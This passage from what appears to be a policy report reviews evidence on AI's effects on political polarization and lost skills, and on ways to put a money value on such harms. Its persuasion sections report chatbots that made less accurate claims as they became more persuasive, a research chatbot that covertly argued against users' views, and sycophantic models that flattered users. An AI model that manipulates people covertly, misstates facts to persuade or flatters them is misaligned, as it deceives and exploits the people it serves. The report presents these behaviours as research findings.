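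*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under another title) reports a later experiment that targeted hostile posts specifically. A language model scored political posts on X for eight traits, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants saw. For a week in the summer of 2024, a browser extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. The 1,256 participants included control groups whose feeds stayed the same.

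Users who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and users who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees cooler. The effect reversed when the treatment did, which is good evidence that the posts caused it. Its size is much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues took the final measurement a day after the week ended, so they don't know how long the change lasted.

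Stray and colleagues ran a longer test around the same election. For six months, they compared five alternative ranking systems with a control group, among 9,386 people who used the desktop versions of Facebook, Reddit and X. One system promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults, and another inserted articles from 95 news organizations. Across the five systems, the gap between the parties' ratings fell by an average of about 1.5 degrees. A broader index, which included comfort with having friends from the other party, fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small shift relative to the spread in people's answers. The researchers found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

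These two experiments show that a platform could reduce hostility a little by changing its feed, but they don't show whether the existing algorithms increased it. Piccardi and colleagues think X's algorithm probably amplifies hostile posts, because political posts attract more engagement than other posts. But among political posts, they found that hostile ones attracted no more engagement than moderate ones.

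For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly changed affective polarization. But switching it on moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no comparable effect.

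The asymmetry may explain the earlier null results at Meta. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, and those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off could therefore miss the effects it had when users first started using it. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and people who choose that setting may react differently from everyone else.

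A null result on polarization also does not rule out a small effect. The figures for switching the algorithm on imply a margin of error of roughly ±0.035 standard deviations on an index that combines affective polarization with partisanship, so an effect as small as the one Stray's team found could easily go undetected.

### How far chatbots move opinions

Chatbots have much larger effects in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model, which in most cases was instructed to persuade them. In the average condition, a conversation of about nine minutes moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained.

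The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and their claims tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. When one version of GPT-4o was told to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccurate claims do not seem to explain the persuasiveness, because telling a model to fabricate information led it to make more of them without making it more persuasive.

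Volume also explains how AI beat skilled humans at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching.

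Opinion shifts are a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults. In the second, a chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. Arguing from information, for example, was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

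In all these trials, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested persuasion in conversations where users mostly chose the topics. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it regularly. For some users, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

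The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added prompts about economics to the home page. This rarity only partly explains why the chatbot persuaded so little, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention persuades much less than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

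In a hypothetical ballot question on basic income, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). A shift of that size can decide a close election, so the result does not prove that such campaigns are safe. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarized issues. They cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with its Claude chatbot in late September 2026.

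### Persuasion can widen or narrow the gap

A persuasive chatbot does not necessarily polarize people. Suppose half the voters rate their support for a policy at 20 out of 100, half rate it at 80, and a chatbot can move anyone by 10 points.

| What the chatbot does | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Argues for the policy with everyone | 30 | 90 | 60 |
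| Argues against each user's view | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Agrees with each user | 10 | 90 | 80 |

The second row shows mass persuasion without polarization. If one company or government controlled the chatbot, many people would reasonably object to this row more than to the last one, even though a measure of the gap would not detect it.

It is unclear which row of the table best describes real chatbots. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which brief conversations with flattering chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering chatbots and regarded them as unbiased, so a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to offer the kind of chatbot described in the last row. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026),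 in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models already affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, though they studied personal conduct, not politics.

Burn-Murdoch reached a more hopeful conclusion in the Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and social beliefs to test how popular chatbots steer political conversations, and found that all of them nudge people away from the extremes. Hvylya reports that Grok steers toward the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the centre-left, and that the moderating effect held even when the chatbots knew a user's politics. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" as social science. For this report, the analysis's main limitation is that it tests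 which way chatbots push people, but not how far people move after months of choosing their own chatbot and questions.

Arguing with a chatbot may also harden some people's views. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, moderates seemed easier to convince, and people with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. That finding came from an exploratory reading of the conversations, so it is weaker evidence than the randomized comparisons.

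### Effects that pass through other people

All these experiments compare people who live in the same society. Suppose that a feed makes its user more hostile by an amount D, and that living among other users makes everyone more hostile by a further amount S. This further hostility could come from angrier relatives, journalists who write to suit the algorithm, or parties that choose more combative candidates. Because S affects the control group as much as the treated group, researchers who subtract one group's hostility from the other's measure only D, even though the feed's total effect on a user is D + S.

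The short length of experiments causes a similar problem. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks an experiment lasts.

The true harm could be smaller than the experiments found, because S could just as well be negative as positive. If two rival campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots on the same voters, each conversation may move a voter by 10 points while the campaigns cancel each other out. Users who learn that a chatbot is biased may also warn their friends. People who believe that AI polarizes society and people who believe that AI calms it can both blame any null result on effects the experiment missed, so the gap in the evidence doesn't support either view over the other.

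There is some indirect evidence about the sign of S for feeds. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which less polarized users went on to like and share less polarizing content, and they expect creators to change what they make if algorithms reward different posts. This suggests that changing the feed for everyone would do more than their own experiment could detect. A direct test would change the feed for whole towns or countries and compare them with others.

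### Is less polarization better?

Most studies treat a fall in polarization as an improvement, but Stray and colleagues regard disagreement and conflict as basic features of democracy. They object only to the kind that hardens into loyalty to one side and hostility to the other. They link that kind to political intolerance, weaker support for democratic norms and sometimes violence, but acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence for the last two links.

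Hostility toward a party can be a reasonable response to its conduct. If a party began to excuse attacks on its opponents, many voters would rate it lower. A feed that hid the news from them would keep their ratings up, which would count as success on a feeling thermometer. A drop in people's ratings of their own party is also ambiguous, because it may reflect healthy independence or disengagement from politics.

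Convergence can also do harm if everyone converges on the same mistake. If the public took its moderate opinions from a few similar chatbots, people's errors would be less independent and so less likely to cancel out, as with the pooled guesses in the previous section. But some persuasion helps. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average.

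A Pigouvian tax on AI's contribution to polarization is harder to justify than one on a harm whose size alone is uncertain, because AI could increase or reduce polarization, and reducing polarization could be good or bad. The case for a tax is stronger in the narrow case of hostile posts in feeds, where the experiments agree on the direction of the effect and few people would defend the posts themselves.

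### What a regulator could charge for

Of the five measurement requirements, polarization comes closest to meeting the one that a harm be traceable to a source. Researchers can change one platform's feed and attribute the average difference in users' hostility to that feed. No one can make a similar attribution for an answer that a stranger never posted. But researchers still cannot tell which users the feed made more hostile, so the finding would be of little use to an individual plaintiff.

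It is hard to establish a baseline for measuring social media's effect on polarization. US polarization was rising for decades before social media existed, and almost nobody now lives in a society without ranked feeds. Even in a single experiment on X, the algorithm's measured effect on opinions depended on whether the starting point was the chronological feed or the algorithmic one.

Usage would be a poor basis for a tax on polarization. In the six-month experiment, the less polarizing feeds increased time spent on X by 0.32 minutes a day and reduced time spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes. A tax per minute would therefore have charged X more for doing less harm. A tax on political conversations with chatbots would be no better, because it would also cover the ones that talk people out of conspiracy theories. A tax on polarization itself would have to be based on a survey scale, and a platform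 could then reduce its bill by making people dislike their own party.

Polarization has no market price either. Experiments that pay people to deactivate their social media accounts measure what an account is worth to its user, not how much people's hostility harms the rest of society.

The effects that experiments have found appear within weeks, while the company responsible is still there to pay. Slower changes in parties and political identities might take decades to show. Some effects also outlast their cause. Users who followed new activists because of X's algorithm kept following them after switching it off, so a tax that persuaded the company to abandon the algorithm would not by itself restore their old feeds.

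## Lost skills

An AI tool's effect on a person's own abilities can also last after they stop using it.

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task without a tool after relying on it. An accountant who once prepared tax returns by hand may find after five years of using software that she no longer can. Never-skilling is failing to acquire the skill at all, as can happen to a trainee whose software prepares every return from his first week. Mis-skilling is learning a skill wrongly, for instance by absorbing the software's mistaken reading of a tax rule. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites studies that document each of these in medical training or software development.

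Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing a person with their own earlier record. A trainee has no earlier record, so researchers can detect never-skilling only by comparing people who learned with AI to people who learned without it.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so the rate is an accepted measure of the doctor's professional skill.

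*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The software ran only on some days, so doctors kept working both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, while doctors were getting used to it.

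| Period | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. On January 1, 2022, partway through the second period, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer growths to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been examined.

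Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study also lacks data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The largest falls came at the two centres that started with the highest rates. That would happen without any deskilling if those rates had been high partly by luck.

The last row of the table fits either explanation. Doctors found growths less often with AI on than before it arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant. Patients with fewer growths would lower the rate whether the AI was on or off. A loss of skill would too, because the doctor still has to point the camera at a growth before the software can mark it.

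It is also unclear how much patients were harmed. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors lost attention more than knowledge and might recover it quickly, though nobody tested whether they did.

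### Evidence from Japan and the United States

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline at a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms. The study followed detection from 2021 to 2023 and analysed 4,712 matched patients, half of them examined without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved even when they worked without AI, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change.

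This study followed doctors for much longer than the Polish one, but it covered a single centre and was also observational. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the patients examined without AI and only 16 in those examined with it. Okumura and colleagues, answering two critics of the study in *Reply to Henry and East*, attribute this to differences between the patients that their matching had missed. That is plausible, because the cancers averaged two centimetres across and a doctor would hardly need AI to see them, but it means the matching was imperfect. Okumura and colleagues also argue that studies of deskilling have so far differed too much in method to allow a firm conclusion.

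The largest dataset, reported in Calafiore (2026), *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received AI devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not, so the facilities with AI gained about 4.9 percentage points relative to the others. But that gain was measured with AI available, so a doctor whose unaided skill had declined could still count as an improvement. An editorial published with the study warned that trainees could come to depend on the devices, which would hide their lack of skill until the devices were taken away.

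### What happens when researchers take the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Grace Liu and colleagues, reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants practised fractions or reading questions with a chatbot that gave answers on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three questions.

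| Experiment | Correct, after using AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the first version, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the chatbot could reach three by asking it for answers. Weak participants therefore stayed in the AI group but not in the other one. In the second version, everyone took a short test before the chatbot appeared, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

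In the second version, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final questions, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. People chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower score.

The sessions took about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts or builds up. Participants' pay also did not depend on correct answers, so those who had just lost the assistant may have had little motivation to do fractions by hand.

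Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested never-skilling among programmers. They asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they had not used before, and gave half an AI assistant. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

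The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Engineers without AI made more errors during the task and had to fix them on their own, which may be how they learned. The four engineers who handed all the work to the assistant finished fastest but averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, but their scores fit the pattern in the fractions experiment.

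### AI tutors give mixed results

Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students at the University of Maryland in the autumn of 2025 for *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI tutor to their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Among sections of the same course, students with access to the tutor received final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Their recorded participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

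The tutor itself probably did not cause most of this. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes the paper's finding that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor. If the whole effect came through those students, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Only two instructors ended the term with the software set to guide students toward an answer instead of supplying it.

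Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They helped instructors design AI tools for their own classes and measured learning mostly with supervised exams on paper. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). This is better evidence about skill than the Maryland grades, because students had no AI when they sat the exams. But the instructors also received technical support and shared ideas, so part of the gain may have come from instructors thinking more about their teaching.

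Other trials found gains ranging from 0.06 to 0.23 standard deviations. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that access to an AI tutor raised exam performance by 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who first had to read on their own, which counts against the theory that students must struggle before they get help. In a Chilean trial by Gallegos, teaching students how to use an assistant for learning raised final-exam performance by 0.21 standard deviations. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found gains of only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year in Tennessee middle schools, similar to those from practice software without an AI tutor.

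AI assistance can therefore help people build a skill or keep them from acquiring it, and how they use the AI seems to matter more than how much they use it. None of the trials shows the effects of years of daily use.

### Who pays to keep a skill

Employers decide much of how people use AI at work, and they may have little reason to protect their workers' skills. Singh and colleagues draw on the economist Gary Becker's 1962 argument about general skills, which are skills useful to many employers.

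Suppose a law firm could preserve a junior lawyer's ability to draft contracts by having her write some without AI. This would cost the firm $10,000 in lost output, and the skill would be worth $16,000 to any law firm. Rivals would then offer her up to $16,000 more, and her employer would have to match them to keep her. The firm would recover nothing, so it would not spend the $10,000.

She could pay for the practice herself by accepting $10,000 less this year, and would end up $6,000 ahead. So Becker's argument does not imply that people will always train too little. The junior will train too little if she cannot afford the pay cut, if fixed salary bands rule it out, or if she misjudges what she is losing, which would be an internality. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Poulidis and colleagues in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood its long-term harm.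 Acemoglu and Pischke showed in 1999 that employers do pay for some general training when wages rise by less than the skill is worth.

Workers' skill also protects a firm when its AI fails. Suppose an AI system does 90% of its tasks correctly and is unavailable 5% of the time, and a worker gets 60% right unaided. Giving the worker a tenth of the AI's tasks for a year adds mistakes equal to about 2.9% of that year's tasks (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.95). If that practice raises the worker's accuracy to 70%, the firm gets an extra 0.5% of its tasks right in each later year, because the worker does better while the AI is down. These gains take almost six years to make up for the extra mistakes, or about 30 years if the AI is unavailable only 1% of the time.

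A firm may therefore be rational to let the skill go as AI becomes more reliable, even though its staff will then be least prepared when a rare failure comes. But the firm counts only its own losses. If a hospital never pays for some of the harm patients suffer when its AI fails, it will keep too little skill in reserve. That unpaid harm is an externality. An outage at one AI provider could also hit thousands of customers on the same day, and none of them could then borrow skilled staff from the others.

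In the model by Singh and colleagues, a firm chooses how much to involve workers who perform worse than its AI. If workers cannot leave, the firm involves the least skilled most, because they gain the most from practice. If workers can leave and all firms pay similar wages, firms also compete by offering jobs that build skills, which can shift practice toward the most skilled of these workers. Freedom to leave reduces practice when workers care little about building skills, as Becker's argument suggests, but may not when they care a lot. Of two identical firms, one can end up training people while the other hires from the shared pool.

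Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show how better AI assistance can reduce output in the long run. Suppose output is the sum of a worker's skill, initially 60, and the AI's help, initially 20. Better AI raises the help to 30, so output rises from 80 to 90. But the worker then puts in less effort and gets less practice, and if skill falls to 45, output settles at 75. Whether this happens depends on how strongly skill responds to the AI's help compared with how strongly output does. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong do not estimate either response for a real occupation.

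### Leaving AI can cost more than adopting it

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which people copy peers who are more successful. Working without AI gives a person a benefit equal to their skill, s, which ranges from 0 (complete novice) to 1 (expert). Working with AI gives a fixed benefit, b. Skill grows toward 1 while people work without AI and decays toward 0 while they rely on it.

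A population of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1. But once everyone has lost their skill, they keep using AI even if b falls to just below 1, because anyone who gives it up starts again near 0. With Lambiotte's default settings, the population returns to unaided work only if b falls below 0.32, or below 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. The speed at which skill erodes does not affect this threshold.

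Suppose low prices raise b to 1.1 and everyone adopts AI, then prices rise until b falls to 0.6. Everyone would then be better off as an expert. But if a person's skill after t years of practice is 1 − e^(−0.2t), someone starting from nothing needs 4.6 years to match the income from using AI. Counting the income they lose while learning, they break even only after about 11 years. A provider that knew this could raise its prices a long way before its customers left.

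The model may exaggerate the trap because the people in it look at what their peers earn today and do not plan ahead. Someone who foresaw the price rise could keep practising. In the model, AI users also end up with no skill in the long run, and skill is useless when working with AI, which is hard to believe of programming or medicine. AI has also been getting better, so a lasting fall in its benefit would probably have to come from higher prices or the loss of a provider.

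### Is it a harm if the tool is always there?

People have given up many skills without much regret. Few can shoe a horse, and most are content to let a calculator do long division. Keeping an old skill takes time that could go into learning a new one, and if AI does the work better, insisting that humans do it can hurt the people it is meant to serve.

The colonoscopy figures allow a rough estimate of this trade-off. If detection rises by 4.9 points when AI is on, as in the American study, and falls by 6 points when it is off, as in the Polish one, average detection is worse only if AI is off in more than 45% of examinations. Treating both changes as proportions of the starting rate lowers the threshold to about 31%. Average detection would be clearly higher at a hospital that nearly always uses AI, even if the whole Polish decline was deskilling. This calculation assumes that the American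 gain already includes any loss of skill. In Poland, detection was lower even with AI on, so if deskilling explains that, there was no gain to offset the loss.

An average is also the wrong guide where one failure could be catastrophic. An air traffic controller may need her unaided skill for only ten minutes a year, but lacking it then could cause a collision.

The objection to relying on permanent access is stronger when people need a skill to use the tool well. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging, the skill programmers need to notice when an AI's code is wrong. Other AI systems can do some of this checking, but someone still has to judge whether to trust them. Some skills are also needed to learn others. A child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra, as Grace Liu and colleagues point out, even if a chatbot is always available to do the fractions. And people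 who no longer work problems out for themselves have less to add to shared knowledge, which is a loss to others.

Losing a skill to AI is harmful only when the tool might be unavailable when it is badly needed, or when the person needed the skill to direct the tool or to learn something else. Much of this harm falls on the person who relied on the AI, and a Pigouvian tax should cover only the part that falls on others.

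### A loss that shows only when the AI is off

Lost skill is easier to measure than political hostility. Detection rates and exam scores are accepted measures, and the Polish centres had records from before they introduced AI to use as a baseline. But hours of AI use would be a poor unit to tax, because an hour of hints and an hour of finished answers can have opposite effects on skill. For trainees, the baseline may also disappear once every medical student learns with AI, because there will be no students trained without it to compare them with.

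The source of lost skills is easier to identify in a hospital with one brand of device than in an office where staff switch between several chatbots. Even in the hospital, the manufacturer supplied the tool, managers decided when to run it, and doctors decided how closely to keep watching. Any of them could have prevented some of the loss.

Wages are a misleading measure of skill. If AI makes contracts cheap to draft, a lawyer's pay for drafting falls even when her ability has not changed. Her wage also leaves out what her skill would be worth to clients if the AI failed.

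Detecting the loss in time is the hardest requirement to meet. A hospital that uses AI can record better results every year while its doctors' unaided skill declines, so a tax office or a court would see no sign of damage in the usual figures. Periodic tests without the AI could be useful for monitoring, because the decline is hidden while the AI is on. Otherwise, the decline may be discovered only many years later, when an outage or a steep price rise forces doctors to work without the AI. By then the doctors who could have retrained their colleagues may have retired, so it may be worth paying to preserve unaided skills while those doctors are still at work.

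## Putting a money value on harms that have no market

Economists have put money values on damage to shorelines and the climate, although nobody buys or sells a clean shoreline or a stable climate. The lack of a market for political goodwill therefore does not by itself prevent economists from valuing damage to it. They also point out that a regulator who leaves a harm out of a cost-benefit calculation has valued it at zero, which is a good reason to use even uncertain values. In 2007 a US appeals court found a fuel-efficiency rule arbitrary because the government had failed to consider the cost of carbon pollution, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (Carbon Dioxide, Methane, Nitrous Oxide)* (2017, still updated).

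### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. Fishermen could work out what they had lost from the price of fish. Many Americans who would never go near the place also felt they had lost something. Economists call the value such people place on a site passive-use value. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, describe how they estimated the loss of this value for the State of Alaska, which was preparing to sue.

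Their method, contingent valuation, is a stated-preference survey, which asks people what they would pay for something they cannot buy. Interviewers told 1,043 people across the United States about the damage, including an estimated 75,000 to 150,000 dead birds, and then about a ten-year programme of escort ships that would prevent another such spill. Each person said whether they would vote for the programme if it cost their household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, assigned at random. Support fell from 67% at $10 to 34% at $120. A second question, with a higher or lower amount, narrowed the range of what each household would pay.

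| Most the household would pay | Share of households | Value counted, at the bottom of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Under $5 | 28.6% | $0 |
| $5 to $10 | 2.9% | $5 |
| $10 to $30 | 15.0% | $10 |
| $30 to $60 | 15.7% | $30 |
| $60 to $120 | 15.7% | $60 |
| $120 to $250 | 13.2% | $120 |
| Over $250 | 8.8% | $250 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives an average of at least $53.60 per household, about $22 of which comes from the 8.8% who would pay more than $250. Carson and colleagues preferred the median, about $30, because a few very generous answers cannot distort it. Multiplying the median by roughly 91 million English-speaking households gave a loss of $2.8 billion. The $53.60 average would have given $4.87 billion, and the average from a curve fitted to the same answers would have given $7.19 billion.

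Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion in damages and restitution, on top of the more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration, so the survey was never tested at trial. Two years after the first survey, another organisation put the same questionnaire to a national sample and got almost identical answers.

### What an expert panel made of such surveys

Stable answers can still be wrong. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing the federal rules on oil-spill damages, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to use. The panel took several criticisms of the method seriously in its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993). In one study, people said they would pay as much to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled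 ponds as to save 200,000. They may have been expressing general concern for wildlife, or enjoying feeling generous, without valuing those birds.

People also say they would pay more than they actually do. When researchers asked for donations to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers, more people agreed to give when the request was hypothetical than gave when it was real. Someone who says she would pay $50 to prevent one oil spill might say the same about a hundred other environmental problems, until her promises added up to more than her income.

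The panel still concluded that a careful survey could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". It recommended in-person interviews, a yes-or-no vote on a specific tax, and reminders that paying the tax would leave people less money for other things. It also advised asking what people would pay to prevent a harm rather than what they would accept as compensation, because the second question tends to produce much larger sums. Carson and colleagues had already done most of this.

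Contingent valuation can supply a missing money value, but it needs the size of the harm as an input. Interviewers in the Alaska survey could tell respondents how many birds had died and how long the species would take to recover. In a similar survey about AI and shared knowledge, interviewers would have to say how much of that knowledge AI will destroy, which nobody knows. Respondents would make their own guesses, and the survey would put a value on the harm they guessed.

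Arrow and colleagues also suggested a method that may suit AI better. They proposed setting standard values for a few reference oil spills and asking people whether a new spill was worse or less bad than those. Market researchers had found that people were more reliable at choosing between two products than at saying how much they would pay for either. Similarly, people who could not put a price on a more hostile political climate might still be able to say whether they would give up more to avoid it than to avoid a familiar kind of pollution.

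### Values inferred from behaviour

Revealed-preference methods infer value from what people already do, which avoids hypothetical questions. The travel-cost method treats the cost of getting to a place as the price of visiting it. Suppose people who live near a lake spend $5 on each trip and go four times a year, while people farther away spend $15 and go twice. If visits fall in a straight line as the cost rises, they reach zero at $25 a trip. The nearer residents then get an average of $10 of value per trip beyond what they spend, or $40 a year, so each of them would lose $40 of value if an oil spill closed the lake for a year.

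The hedonic method compares the prices of houses that are alike except for one feature. If houses beside a noisy road sell for $15,000 less than similar ones on a quiet street, the difference is an estimate of what buyers would pay to avoid the noise. The estimate will be wrong if the noisy road also has worse schools, or if buyers underestimate the noise.

Both methods work only if people know about the harm and can avoid it at some cost. A family can move away from a noisy road, but it cannot buy an otherwise identical house in a less polarized country. The methods also cannot value things that people care about but never use, which is why the Alaska case required a survey.

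Economists can also work from people's reported wellbeing. If living near a wind turbine lowers life satisfaction by 0.05 points and an extra $1,000 of annual income raises it by 0.02, the turbine does $2,500 of harm per person a year. This works even if people don't know what is making them unhappy, but the estimate depends heavily on the income figure. If $1,000 raises satisfaction by only 0.01, the estimate doubles to $5,000. In *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025) suggest building on valuation studies of wind turbines and outdoor advertising to price the harm that digital platforms do by capturing attention. They do not calculate a price, and they point out that an exact one would also have to count the platforms' benefits to third parties.

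### Paying people to leave Facebook

Experimenters can create a market where none exists. In a paid-choice experiment, they ask people for the lowest payment they would accept to give something up, then draw a price at random. Anyone who asked for less than the price receives the full price and has to give the thing up. If a month of Facebook is worth $60 to a user, her best answer is $60. If she asks for $90 and the price is $80, she misses a $20 gain. If she asks for $40 and the price is $50, she has to give up Facebook for $10 less than it is worth to her.

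Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues used this approach in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. Among those who would accept less than $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and kept the rest as a control group.

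Leaving Facebook freed up about an hour a day and raised wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. People knew less about the news and their views on policy became less polarized, but their dislike of the other party did not measurably change. So users wanted $100 to give up something that, on average, made them slightly less happy. Some may have misjudged their own interests, which would be an internality. But people also use Facebook to hear about events and keep up with relatives, and they may reasonably value that even if it doesn't improve their mood.

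The political effect did not replicate in a much larger experiment, with more than 35,000 participants. Allcott and another group of colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election, and the effects on both kinds of polarization were close to zero. Multiplying the earlier effect by a price per unit of polarization would have produced a large damage figure for a harm that the larger study did not detect.

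### Paying for everyone to leave

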